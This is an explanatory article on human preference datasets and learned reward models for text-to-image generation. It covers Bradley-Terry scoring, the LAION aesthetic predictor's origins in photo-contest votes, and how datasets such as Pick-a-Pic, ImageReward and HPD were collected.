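# Human preference datasets and learned reward models for text-to-image generation

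## What is a reward model for generated images, and what is it used for?

A reward model for generated images is a neural network that takes an image, usually with the written prompt used to generate it, and returns a number meant to predict how much people will like the image. Researchers train these models on records of human choices. Since 2023, reward models have become a routine part of building text-to-image generators. Developers use the scores to clean training data, choose among several generated images, compare generators, and adjust a generator so that its images score higher.

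The written description is usually called a prompt. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) collected prompts from users of a public web application, including "A panda bear as a mad scientist". Suppose a generator answers this prompt with two images. Image A shows a panda in a lab coat with a smoking flask, but one paw has melted into the glass. Image B shows a beautifully lit panda with perfect fur, but nothing that suggests a scientist. The person who wrote the prompt clicks on A. This choice is recorded as a preference pair, which consists of two images made for the same prompt and a label that marks the preferred image or a tie. The record doesn't include the person's reason. A reward model receives the prompt with image A and returns a number, then does the same with image B. Its prediction is right if A has the higher number.

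The dominant kinds of image generator start from random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the prompt. Different starting noise leads to a different image, so the same prompt can produce more than one.

Reward models are rarely trained from scratch, and many start from CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI introduced CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* and trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Each training step used a batch of N image-text pairs and adjusted the encoders to raise the cosine similarity of the two vectors (the cosine of the angle between them) for the N true pairs and lower it for the N² − N false combinations. The batches held 32,768 pairs, which makes over a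 billion false combinations per step. After training, a photograph of a panda has a vector close to that of the words "a panda" and far from that of "a bicycle". *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) used this similarity to score captions written for existing images. The score is the similarity multiplied by 2.5, with negative values set to zero. The researchers chose 2.5 because the raw values they saw ranged only from about 0 to about 0.4.

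Other scorers start from a vision-language model, a language model that also takes images as input and can answer questions about them. Such a model can score images without any training on preferences. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), Bhatnagar asked one whether a picture showed what the prompt described and used the probability of "yes" as the score.

### From two scores to a predicted choice

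Training on choices needs a rule that turns two scores into a probability. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring image A to image B depends only on the difference between their scores, s_A and s_B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

If A scores 21.0 and B scores 20.5, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 1/(1 + exp(−0.5)), or about 62%. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) starts from an equivalent form, in which every item has a positive strength p and A beats B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). The score is then the logarithm of the strength, and a gap of 0.5 means A is about 1.65 times as strong as B.

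Training adjusts the reward model to give the highest possible probability to the choices people made. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the chosen image. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.47 if the person clicked on A and 0.97 if they clicked on B, so a click on B produces a larger correction.

Adding 100 to both scores leaves the prediction at 62%. The added constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because the training objective constrains only differences within a prompt, as a proof in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, makes explicit. So if an image of a panda scores 21.0 and an image of a bicycle made for another prompt scores 19.0, people would not necessarily like the panda more. Average scores over many prompts can still be used to compare two generators if both were given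 the same prompts, because each prompt's constant then cancels out.

Scores from different reward models are even less comparable. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) scored images from the same six generators with its own reward model and with CLIP. The generators' average scores ranged from −1.24 to 0.26 on ImageReward and from 0.20 to 0.28 on CLIP. A gap of 0.05 is therefore tiny on ImageReward's scale but covers most of the range between the worst and best generators on CLIP's. Comparing such scores requires rescaling them first. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026), for example, rescaled each reward model's scores to a mean of zero and a variance of one within each dataset.

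The Bradley-Terry model simplifies preferences by giving each image a single score. This puts all the images for a prompt in one order, so the model can't represent someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It also can't distinguish indifference from disagreement. It predicts 50% both when people have no preference between two images and when half strongly prefer A and half strongly prefer B.

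The usual test of a reward model is pairwise accuracy, which is the share of preference pairs, kept out of training, in which the model gives the higher score to the image the person chose. Random guessing gets 50%. Only the order of the scores matters, so 21.0 against 20.5 counts the same as 21.0 against 12.0. Some published figures have a different baseline because they include ties. Kirstain and colleagues gave a full point when prediction and label matched and half a point when just one of them was a tie. Under that rule, a program that called every pair a tie would score above 50%, because it would earn half a point on each decided pair and a full point on each real tie. Their random baseline is 56.8%, so the 70.5% they report for their own reward model, PickScore, is about 14 points above chance, rather than the 20 that a 50% baseline would suggest.

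### Four uses

Developers use automatic scores to filter training data, because image generators learn from enormous collections of web images, many of them ugly or useless, and scoring lets developers discard the worst without looking at them. The score often comes from an aesthetic predictor, which rates an image's appeal without using the prompt. For *MONET*, Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) started with two web collections totalling about 2.8 billion images and removed those smaller than 512 × 512 pixels or with an aesthetic score below 5.0, which left about 91 million. Scores can also help developers mix training sets of different quality. Tencent's *WeLM-Image* (2026) describes an aesthetic scorer, trained on pairwise judgments by people or models, whose scores are kept for this purpose with the images in a pool of about 600 million.

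In *best-of-n selection*, the generator makes n images for a prompt, and the software keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Kirstain and colleagues made 100 images for each of 100 prompts, varying the starting noise and adding stock phrases to the prompt. In 71.4% of comparisons, human raters preferred the image PickScore scored highest to a random one made from the plain prompt. The method doesn't require training the generator, but each delivered image takes about n times as much computation.

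Researchers use reward models to compare image generators. They give each generator the same prompts, score the images with the reward model, and compare the average scores. People can also judge the images directly. On Arena, a public website, visitors vote between images from two generators without knowing which generator made which. Collecting these votes takes time and many people, whereas a reward model can score a new generator within hours.

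Fine-tuning uses the score to change the generator itself. A training algorithm has the generator produce images, scores them, and adjusts the generator's parameters so that high-scoring images become more likely. The standard objective, given in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is to maximize the average reward minus a penalty that grows as the generator moves away from its original behaviour. The penalty is included because a generator can learn to raise the score without making better pictures. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million Arena votes and combined it with separate checks on the prompt's requirements. Fine-tuning the generator FLUX.2-dev on the combination raised its Arena rating by 69 points.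 On the standard Elo scale, a 69-point lead means winning about 60% of direct comparisons.

Best-of-n selection and fine-tuning are both ways to improve generated images with a reward model, and the choice between them depends partly on the number of prompts. Selection requires extra compute for every prompt, whereas fine-tuning requires it only during training. Bhatnagar estimates that best-of-16 selection uses as much extra compute as a 1,000 GPU-hour training run after about 134,000 prompts.

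### Why FID and CLIP similarity were not enough

Researchers had automatic measures before they had reward models. The best known is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced. It takes a set of generated images and a set of real ones and runs both through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs. It then summarizes the features of each set by their mean (m for the generated images, m_w for the real ones) and their covariance matrix (C and C_w), and computes

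FID = |m − m_w|² + Tr(C + C_w − 2(C·C_w)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower value means that the two sets resemble each other more. The formula has no place for a prompt. One could shuffle all the generated images among the prompts, so that the panda answers the request for a bicycle, and the FID would not change. Nor does it give a score to a single image, which rules it out for best-of-n selection.

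FID can also contradict human preferences. Kirstain and colleagues had people rank images from nine generator settings on 100 captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with descriptions. The settings' win rates according to FID correlated at −0.900 with their win rates according to people, so the settings FID favoured tended to be the ones people liked less. They suggest this is because of guidance, a control for how strongly the prompt steers the image. Strong guidance makes vivid pictures, which people tend to like but which look less like MS-COCO's photographs. Since the nine settings were three generators at three levels of guidance each, the experiment was especially likely to expose this weakness, and −0.900 is probably not typical. Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.09) between FID and human rankings of six generators, though their human judges saw images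 for different prompts from those used to compute FID. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) still calls FID the most popular measure of its kind, while listing a series of studies that question its match with human judgment.

CLIP similarity avoids both of FID's structural faults because it scores one image at a time and uses the prompt. However, CLIP was trained only to tell which text belongs to which image, and a dull or flawed picture of a panda matches the words "a panda" as well as a good one does. Its training included no information about which of two matching images people prefer. On preference pairs from the ImageReward data, Xu and colleagues measured a pairwise accuracy of 54.8% for CLIP, and Su and colleagues measured 57.1%, where chance is 50%. CLIP is also not fully reliable at matching. When Su and colleagues gave it one image and two descriptions that differed in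 the positions of the objects, it picked the correct description 48.9% of the time.

### What one choice can mix together

In the example of the two pandas, image A is more faithful to the prompt because it shows a panda who is also a mad scientist. Image B has fewer defects, since its panda has no melted paw, and it is probably more visually appealing because of its light and fur. The person weighed all of this and chose A, but the reward model receives only the label "A" from that judgment. Someone with different priorities could have chosen B.

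This matters because an image can do well on one quality and badly on another. Two images for one prompt often differ in style, defects and correctness at once, and Su and colleagues argue that a reward model can therefore reach high pairwise accuracy by favoring the more appealing image, without learning to check the prompt carefully. Kirstain and colleagues saw a mild form of this in PickScore, which often chose prettier images than CLIP did, sometimes even when they matched the prompt less well.

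Some developers respond by scoring the qualities separately. For the training data of *Intern Lumina U2* (2026), a vision-language model rated each image from 0 to 100 on aesthetics, image quality (which covers artifacts and anatomical errors) and prompt following, among other things. The developers discarded every image below 60 on prompt following, however attractive it was, and then kept the top 70% by aesthetics. *Fine-T2I* (2026) also used separate filters, for a set of generated images meant for fine-tuning. An aesthetic predictor removed the unattractive ones. To catch mismatches with the prompt and visible defects, its developers first considered HPSv2 and HPSv3, two reward models trained on human preferences, but found that both missed too many, so they used a slower vision-language model instead. The two steps together removed about 70% of the image-text pairs.

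## How did photo-contest votes become a score for generated images?

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, released in 2022, scores how attractive an image looks on a scale of roughly 1 to 10. Stable Diffusion, one of the first openly available text-to-image generators, was trained largely on images that scored above 5. Researchers still use the predictor to judge generated images. Most of the predictor's training data came from photographs that amateurs had entered in online contests, years before such generators existed.

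### Votes on photographs

On dpchallenge.com, photographers compete in themed contests called challenges. Each challenge has a title, such as "Skyscape", and a short description. Members submit photographs that fit the theme and score one another's entries from 1 to 10. The three entries with the highest average scores win ribbons. For *AVA* (2012), Murray, Marchesotti and Perronnin collected about 255,000 photographs from 1,447 of these challenges, together with the votes. Each photograph has between 78 and 549 votes, with an average of 210.

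*NIMA* (Talebi and Milanfar, 2017) reports that the votes on a photograph have a standard deviation of 1.43 points on average, so the mean of 210 votes is precise, with a standard error of only about 0.1. But it measures one community's taste. In *Models All The Way Down*, Buschek and Thorp looked at the site's 50 most active reviewers. Of the 41 who gave a location, 95% were in the United States, Canada or Europe.

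The votes also depend on the theme. Murray and colleagues noticed that voters agreed more in "free studies", which set no subject, than in challenges with specific requirements. They thought voters probably disagreed about how well the entries met those requirements. A theme therefore works a little like a prompt, and a vote can reflect both a photograph's appeal and its faithfulness to the theme. The challenges "Despair", "Fear" and "Pain" were among the lowest scoring, averaging about 4.8, compared with about 5.5 for AVA as a whole. The researchers suspected that gloomy themes lower the votes, although the entries may also have been weaker photographs.

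For these reasons, Murray and colleagues warned against using such scores without their context. Researchers had taken the numbers for granted, they wrote, which made it "difficult to understand what the aesthetic classifiers really model". They published the theme and the full set of votes for each photograph. The full set shows how much voters disagreed, which an average hides. One entry in a challenge called "Faceless" had an unremarkable average of 5.46 but a variance of 5.27, or a standard deviation of 2.3 points. Many voters found the picture funny, while others may have found it rude. Among photographs with similar averages, those that divided voters tended to have unconventional subjects or techniques.

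### Predicting the whole vote

Many early models trained on AVA did not use this information and sorted photographs into two classes, good if the average vote was above 5 and bad otherwise. NIMA, developed at Google, predicts how the votes are spread over the ten possible scores. To build it, Talebi and Milanfar took a neural network already trained to recognize objects in photographs and replaced its last layer with ten outputs, one for the share of votes at each score.

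Training then needs a penalty for predicting the wrong distribution. NIMA uses the earth mover's distance, which measures how much of one distribution one would have to move, and how far, to turn it into the other:

EMD(p, q) = ( (1/N) · Σₖ |CDF_p(k) − CDF_q(k)|^r )^(1/r)

Here p is the real distribution of votes and q is the predicted one. N is the number of possible scores (10), the sum runs over k from 1 to 10, and CDF_p(k) is the share of votes at score k or lower. Talebi and Milanfar set r to 2 in training.

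Suppose photograph X gets half its votes at 5 and half at 6, while photograph Y gets half at 3 and half at 8. Both average 5.5, so a model trained on averages makes no error if it gives both 5.5. But if NIMA predicts X's distribution for Y, the cumulative shares of votes differ by 0.5 at the scores 3, 4, 6 and 7. The distance between the two distributions is √(4 × 0.25 / 10), or about 0.32, and training to reduce it pushes the network towards predicting two separate peaks for Y.

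The distance also depends on the order of the scores. If everyone votes 5, the penalty is 0.32 for predicting that everyone votes 6 and 0.71 for predicting that everyone votes 10. Cross-entropy, the usual penalty for classifiers, depends only on the probability given to the correct score, so it would be the same for both predictions.

On photographs kept out of training, the best version of NIMA sorted 81.5% into the correct class, compared with 66.7% for the original AVA classifier. These figures somewhat overstate how good both models are, because more than half of AVA's photographs average above 5, so calling every photograph good would already score above 50%. Rank correlation is more informative. It is 1 when a model puts the photographs in the same order as the voters and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. NIMA predicted the average vote fairly well (0.61) but not the standard deviation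 (0.22), which measures how much voters disagreed about a photograph.

Murray and Gordo (2017), in *A deep architecture for unified aesthetic prediction*, tested whether learning the distribution of votes also helps a network predict the average. The benefit was very small. A network trained on averages had a rank correlation of 0.659, and a nearly identical one trained on distributions had 0.665. Their best network, built on a stronger image classifier and first retrained to recognize objects in AVA's photographs, reached 0.709. They also found that they could raise the predicted average of most images, sometimes by a point or more, with pixel changes invisible to the eye.

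### From photographs to web images

LAION is a German non-profit organization that publishes open datasets. Its founder, the schoolteacher Christoph Schuhmann, wanted to find the good-looking images in LAION-5B, a collection of 5.86 billion image-text pairs from the web. As Schuhmann (2022) explained in *LAION-Aesthetics*, the predictor doesn't process the image directly. It starts from the vector that CLIP ViT-L/14, one of OpenAI's CLIP models, computes for the image. This vector has 768 numbers, v₁ to v₇₆₈, and the score is a weighted sum of them:

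score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₇₆₈v₇₆₈ + b

Training sets only the weights w and the constant b. The loading code in IQA-PyTorch's *Source code for pyiqa.archs.laion_aes_arch* gives the average rating as the target, and the name of the weights file indicates that training minimized the mean squared error. The network in *aesthetic scorer*, a copy of the predictor for use as a reward in fine-tuning, has five layers with no nonlinear function between them, so together they are equivalent to the single sum above.

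A weighted sum is quick to compute for billions of images, but each of the 768 numbers contributes in the same way whatever the others are. If grain suits a war photograph but spoils a product photograph, the predictor can reflect this only if CLIP's vector already represents the difference.

The first version was trained on just 4,000 or 5,000 rated images (LAION has published both figures), all of them generated by AI. For the second version, Schuhmann combined AVA with two newer sources. Biderman, in *Simulacra Aesthetic Captions*, describes the first as a public-domain set of over 238,000 images that users generated from more than 40,000 prompts, with 176,000 ratings from 1 to 10. The users made and rated the images through a bot on Discord, a chat platform. The second source, LAION-Logos, consists of logos from the web, and Schuhmann added it to improve the scoring of images that contain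 text. Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, reconstructed the history of the predictor and counted the ratings in each source:

| Source | Who rated | Rated images | Ratings per image (mean) | Ratings per image (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVA | Members of dpchallenge.com | 255,530 | 210.1 | 201 |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 294 people | 146,372 | 1.2 | 1 |
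| LAION-Logos | 18 people | 26,730 | 1.48 | 1 |

Of the 294 people who rated images for Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, the 50 most active gave 87.4% of the ratings, so the dataset reflects less variety of opinion than the number of raters implies. According to its documentation, most participants were AI developers and enthusiasts, probably from the United States and Europe, who liked fantasy and "nerdy" subjects.

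LAION-Logos has hardly any documentation, and Schuhmann's announcement gives its size as 15,000 rather than 26,730. The data was published as *aesthetic logo ratings*. Each rater gave a logo two scores, one for how professional it looked and one for personal preference. A single account rated nearly every logo in the public preview. Some entries contain a score of −1, which is outside the scale and presumably marks an image the rater rejected or skipped. The averages include these values, so one logo that received −1, 3, 5 and −1 for professionalism has a listed average of 1.5. It is unclear whether Schuhmann removed such entries before training.

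He trained several networks of different sizes and chose the simple linear model by eye, because he thought it gave the most appealing results when it ranked images from LAION-5B. Some of the others had slightly lower error. In an explanatory video that Taylor and colleagues found, he says that he also used his own taste to decide how to combine the datasets, and included each of them once. He had by then lost some of the code that prepared the data.

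There was a reasonable case for not choosing the network on lowest error alone. The error measured how well a network matched ratings of contest photographs, AI images and logos, and a network with a lower error can still be worse at sorting web images, which was the task. A panel of people ranking a sample of web images could have tested this. Without such a test, nobody can tell how much of the linear model's advantage was real and how much was one person's taste.

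### What the averages left out

Each image in the combined training data had one number as its target. Photographs X and Y from the example above would both have 5.5, so the predictor could not learn that people disagree about one of them. Using a single number discarded AVA's detailed record of opinion but lost little from the other two sources, because most of their images had only one rating.

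Averaging also hid how many votes each image's score was based on. AVA has about 54 million votes, more than 99% of the total, but only 60% of the training images. A generated image that one Discord user rated 8 counted as much as a photograph that 200 people had rated 8 on average. If people disagree about generated images as much as they do about contest photographs, a single rating typically misses the average opinion by more than a point. Much of this random error cancels out over 146,000 images, but the predictor still learned the shared preferences of the 50 most active raters as if they were general.

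The predictor also received the scores without the contest themes. Schuhmann describes its score as a prediction of how people would answer "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?", but the voters on dpchallenge.com were scoring entries in a contest. Entries in "Fear" averaged 4.80, and nothing in the training data showed that the photographers had been asked for something frightening. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model trained this way may confuse an unpleasant mood with poor quality. They also suggest that the large share of photographs helps explain why the predictor favours realistic images.

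### Choosing a cut-off

With the second version of the predictor, LAION scored the 2.37 billion images in LAION-5B that have English captions. It then published overlapping subsets, each with a different minimum score:

| Minimum score | Images | Share of the English images |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 4.75 | 939 million | 40% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
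| 6.25 | 3 million | 0.13% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

The scale runs from 1 to 10, but nearly all the selection happens within two points. Raising the minimum from 5 to 6 removes 98% of the remaining images. Talebi and Milanfar had already observed that models trained on AVA tend to predict scores close to the average of 5.5, because few photos in the dataset have very high or low average scores. The same effect probably explains much of why the scores here are so close together.

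The minimum score of 5 dates from the first version. On that version's page, LAION reported that images scoring above 5 looked good in samples and that those below were of limited use for training image generators. About 43% of the English images scored above 5 on the first version, but only 25% did on the second, so the same cut-off became much stricter.

The developers of Stable Diffusion v1 used the aesthetic predictor to filter training images. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card*, the generator first trained for 431,000 steps on a broad range of web images without an aesthetic filter. It then trained for 515,000 steps on images with a predicted score above 5, a size of at least 512 × 512 pixels and a low estimated chance of a watermark. Version 1.4 added 225,000 steps on the 5+ subset, so about 63% of its training steps used images that had passed the aesthetic filter.

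### The predictor in 2026

No single successor has replaced the predictor, although large developers now often train their own. According to Taylor and colleagues, LAION itself had released no newer aesthetic model by January 2026. LAION had tried to start one with the Stable Horde, a volunteer network for generating images. *Collaboration between LAION and the Stable Horde* (Thoukydidis and hlky, 2023) announced a version that used the same three sources with a larger CLIP model, ViT-H-14, and a plan to collect millions of new ratings through the network. The network was later renamed AI Horde, and its ratings went into a community model called *aesthetics scorer*. Some researchers have moved to another community model, aesthetic_predictor_v2_5, which *Guiding Diffusion Models with Semantically Degraded Conditions* (2026) used to evaluate its images.

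Other researchers still use the 2022 model. *Personalized Image Generation with Reasoning and Reflection* (2026) used it to check that adapting images to a user's taste did not make them uglier. *VIF-Bench* (2026) compared its scores with human ratings of visual quality on 168 generated images and found a rank correlation of 0.44 for the 2022 model and 0.38 for the first version. GPT-5, a far larger model, reached 0.63 on the same benchmark. The 2022 model's scores therefore still give some information about the quality of generated images, but not enough to decide between two images of similar quality.

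Baidu found it inadequate for filtering training data. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) says the scorer gives AI-generated images disproportionately high scores and attributes this to the scorer's training data. Baidu found two newer scorers, ArtiMuse and UniPercept, stronger in general but unreliable across different kinds of images. ArtiMuse, for instance, gave high scores to amateur snapshots of people dancing in parks. Baidu therefore trained a replacement on pairwise choices, asking annotators only which of two images looked more aesthetically pleasing. Tencent also trained a scorer on pairwise judgments for *WeLM-Image*.

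Developers still commonly use fixed cut-offs, whichever predictor they choose. Aubin and colleagues kept the minimum of 5.0 for *MONET*, and *JoyAI-Image* (2026) raised its minimum from 3.0 in the first stage of training to 4.6 in later stages. These cut-offs can't be compared unless they apply to scores from the same predictor, as the two LAION versions show.

AVA is also still used, now mainly as a test. *One Model, Two Minds* (2026) reported rank correlations with AVA's average votes of 0.40 for ArtiMuse and 0.54 for UniPercept, and *Beyond Absolute Scores* (2026) reported 0.40 and 0.59. Neither scorer had trained on AVA, and both did worse than the network that Murray and Gordo trained on it in 2017. The contest votes seem to reflect a specific taste, which even much larger models don't predict well without training on the votes.

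## How are people's preferences between generated images collected?

Most large datasets of preferences between generated images consist of comparisons. People see two or more images made for the same prompt and choose one or rank them. Baidu and Tencent also trained their aesthetic scorers on comparisons instead of ratings from 1 to 10. In some datasets, the people choosing wrote the prompts and wanted the images for themselves, while in others, paid annotators judge images that somebody else requested.

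### Choices logged from users

*Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun et al., 2023) took its data from the chat log of a channel on a Discord server for Stable Diffusion users. People sent prompts to a bot, which replied with several images, usually four. A user who liked one could send it back with the prompt to get refined versions. The researchers searched the log for these exchanges and recorded the image sent back as the preferred one. This gave them 25,205 choices by 2,659 users among 98,807 images. Later papers call the dataset HPD v1, short for Human Preference Dataset.

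These users weren't labelling data, so no instructions influenced their choices. But picking an image to refine is not quite the same as preferring it, since a user might pick a rough image with a promising composition. Choosing one image from four gives three preference pairs, each between the chosen image and one of the others, but the log doesn't record how the user would have ranked the other three.

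For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain and colleagues built a web application where users write a prompt, get two images, and select the better one or declare a tie. A new image then replaces the rejected one, and the user chooses again, until they change the prompt. In a pilot, this design gave better user engagement and agreement between raters than two designs without ties, one showing two images and the other showing four.

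The researchers recruited users through social media and required a Gmail or Discord login. They banned people who ran several copies of the application at once or judged unreasonably fast. They initially limited each user to 1,000 choices and raised the limit from time to time. The application had collected 968,965 choices when they wrote the paper, but their experiments used a filtered version with 583,747 training pairs. The second version of the dataset has 851,293 pairs and 58,960 prompts, according to *FestDPO* (2026), which used it to train image generators.

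### Choices made by paid annotators

For the ImageReward dataset, Xu and colleagues started from DiffusionDB, a public collection of 1.8 million prompts written by users of Stable Diffusion, with the resulting images. They selected 10,000 prompts that differed from one another. Annotators from a professional company then worked through each prompt in three steps:

1. They put the prompt in a category, such as People or Arts, and marked it if it was unclear or harmful.
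2. They rated each image from 1 to 7 for alignment (how well it matches the prompt), for fidelity (whether it is realistic, attractive and free of errors) and overall. They also ticked boxes for problems such as malformed bodies or violent content.
3. They ranked the four to nine images by dragging them into five slots, from best to worst. A slot could hold two images, which counted as tied. The software rejected any ranking that contradicted the earlier ratings.

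Xu and colleagues required prospective annotators to pass a test of how well they agreed with the researchers and with other annotators, and inspectors checked every annotation. After two months, the team had valid rankings for 8,878 prompts, which yielded 136,892 pairs of images.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 50 labellers and 7 checkers to build HPD v2, a larger dataset described in *Human Preference Score v2*. For each prompt in the training set, one labeller ranked four images, each from a different source. Each ranking gives six pairs, so 107,515 rankings gave 645,090 pairs. For the test set, ten labellers ranked the same nine or ten images for each of 400 prompts, which added 153,000 choices. The dataset has 433,760 images. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives this as the number of image pairs, and *FestDPO* repeats the error.

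People applying to annotate HPD v2 ranked 300 groups of images as a test, and the researchers hired 61% of the applicants. Applicants whose rankings differed from the checkers' could still be hired if they explained their choices well, because the researchers considered preference subjective. The researchers list these annotators as experts when comparing HPD v2 with other datasets, but elsewhere describe them as average people with no special training in art.

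HPDv3 adds newer generators and better photographs. For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) collected 57,759 attractive photographs from the internet, had a vision-language model describe them, and gave the descriptions to image generators so that annotators could compare a real photograph with generated images of the same scene. Prospective annotators took a test on pairs that 20 professional artists had already judged, and had to answer at least 16 of 20 correctly, which someone guessing would do about 0.6% of the time. Between 9 and 19 annotators then judged each pair. The dataset also includes 331,955 images from Midjourney, a commercial generator whose users pick one of four images on Discord. Each pick comes from a single user, as in HPD v1.

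The table compares the five datasets. The image counts for Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward come from Ma and colleagues.

| Dataset | Images | Pairs | Prompts | Who judged | The question | Image sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v1 | 98,807 | 73,602 (from 25,205 choices) | 25,205 | 2,659 Discord users | None; users picked an image to refine | Stable Diffusion |
| Pick-a-Pic v1 (training set) | about 638,000 | 583,747 | 37,523 | 4,375 users of the web application | Which of two images do you prefer, or is it a tie? | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, versions of Stable Diffusion XL |
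| ImageReward | about 50,000 | 136,892 | 8,878 | Annotators from a professional company | Rank 4 to 9 images by fidelity, harmlessness and alignment | Stable Diffusion images from DiffusionDB |
| HPD v2 | 433,760 | 798,090 | about 108,000 | 50 paid labellers | Rank 4 images (9 or 10 in the test set) by appeal and match to the prompt | 9 generators, including DALL·E 2, and MS-COCO photographs |
| HPDv3 | 1.08 million | 1.17 million | 103,700 from HPD v2, plus others | 9 to 19 annotators per pair, or one Midjourney user | Which of two images do you prefer, all things considered? | 16 generators, including FLUX.1-dev, plus Midjourney and photographs |

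### How the design affects the data

A prompt rarely describes everything the user wants. Kirstain and colleagues argue that users have an idea in mind, often an incomplete one, and choose the image that fits it. Annotators have only the prompt's wording to judge by, and often choose differently. The user's choice is therefore closer to what a reward model should predict, but the data omits part of the reason for it. However, several paid annotators can judge the same pair, which makes it possible to distinguish clear preferences from near ties.

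The instructions given to annotators can also decide which image wins. In the panda example, the user chose the scientist with the melted paw (image A) over the flawless panda (image B). HPD v2 labellers are instructed to rank the image with better looks and fidelity first, even when the other matches the prompt better, so they would favour image B. The match to the prompt matters mainly when two images look about equally good. In the guidelines' example for the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", a clean picture in which the horns have turned into elf ears ranks above a blurred and malformed one.

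ImageReward's guidelines also usually rank fidelity and harmlessness above alignment, except when one image clearly matches the text better and has only slight flaws. The panda result would therefore depend on how bad the annotator thought the paw was. A reward model trained on either dataset learns these rules along with the annotators' own taste. In MHP, another large dataset, annotators judge four qualities separately.

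According to the supplement to *HPSv3*, HPDv3's annotators were asked to choose the image they preferred, weighing factors such as detail, artistry and aesthetics rather than only the match with the text. However, two sample records in the same supplement describe annotators as having identified an image as synthetic, which is a different task. That wording may be left over from another project, but it leaves some doubt about what all the annotators were asked.

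Datasets also differ in whether they allow ties. When a Pick-a-Pic user declares a tie, PickScore is trained to predict 50% for each image. In ImageReward, tied images produce no training pair. Its images are ranked into five slots, so a ranking of nine images has at least four tied pairs and gives at most 32 training pairs instead of 36. In HPD v2, every pair has a winner, so if a labeller sees no difference between two images, the label is close to random. The training set has only one labeller per pair, so these cases can't be detected from disagreement between labellers.

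Rankings give more pairs per hour of work, but the pairs aren't independent. If a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, their preference for A over C follows. One misplaced image can also make several pairs wrong. And a ranking can't record circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A), which the Bradley-Terry model can't represent, even if the same labeller would have expressed them when judging the pairs one at a time. Pick-a-Pic's pairs are linked for a different reason, because an image that keeps winning stays on the screen and appears in consecutive pairs.

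Raw prompts show what users type, but it is often hard to judge images against them. Wu and colleagues found the name of the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski in about 15% of DiffusionDB's prompts and the name of the art website ArtStation in 28.5%. One prompt for the goddess Isis included both "renaissance oil painting" and hyperrealism. For HPD v2, they had ChatGPT remove such style words and rewrite each prompt as one clear sentence before generating the images. The Isis prompt became a request for a regal depiction of the goddess, with no mention of paint. Another prompt was for a portrait of Robert Redford as a Star Wars character, and the rewritten version left out Redford. The labellers read the same rewritten prompts that the generators received, but the dataset contains fewer of the long lists of style words that many users write. ImageReward's annotators got the prompts with a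 machine translation into Chinese and were told to search online for artists and styles they didn't know.

Ma and colleagues kept an annotated pair for training only if the annotators' "confidence" exceeded 95%. This is not simply the share of votes, since one sample pair has a confidence of 0.98 with eight of nine annotators in agreement. Such a filter removes many mistakes, but it also removes pairs on which people really disagree, so the remaining pairs are easier to predict. A reward model that uses them is trained on fewer pairs of similar quality, although best-of-n selection often has to choose between such images.

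The mix of generators also determines how different the two images in a pair are. *Arena as Offline Reward* (2026) ranked the generators in Pick-a-Pic v2 by their wins and found that most were versions of Stable Diffusion XL. A reward model trained on comparisons between these versions learns about small differences within one family of generators. HPDv3 includes generators of very different designs and ages, so more of its pairs have an obvious winner.

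### How many people and prompts supply the data

The number of pairs can make a dataset look more varied than it is. Wu and colleagues found that 34.9% of the pairs in Pick-a-Pic come from 4.7% of the distinct prompts, each of which appears more than 50 times. That is roughly 1,800 prompts with an average of over 100 pairs each. Kirstain and colleagues reduced the effect in training by weighting each pair in inverse proportion to how often its prompt appears. They also drew their validation and test sets from 1,000 different users, with one pair from each.

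ImageReward has about 15 pairs per prompt, and 65% of its prompts belong to two categories, People and Arts. HPDv3 limits repetition more strictly by linking each prompt to at most 50 images.

HPD v2 has the most prompts per labeller. Its 50 labellers made nearly 800,000 pairwise choices, or about 16,000 each on average. By comparison, the average Pick-a-Pic user contributed 133 training pairs, and no HPD v1 user contributed more than 267 choices. A labeller with unusual taste therefore has far more influence in HPD v2. HPD v2 and HPDv3 also relied mostly on young people. Of the 57 people who worked on HPD v2, 50 were under about 35, and 89% of HPDv3's annotators were between 18 and 40.

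Studying the effect of individual taste requires knowing which choices came from the same person. HPD v2 doesn't identify who made each choice, but Pick-a-Pic includes anonymous user numbers. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used them to fit a separate reward model to each of the 631 most active users, all of whom had contributed more than 50 pairs.

### Unsafe content and consent

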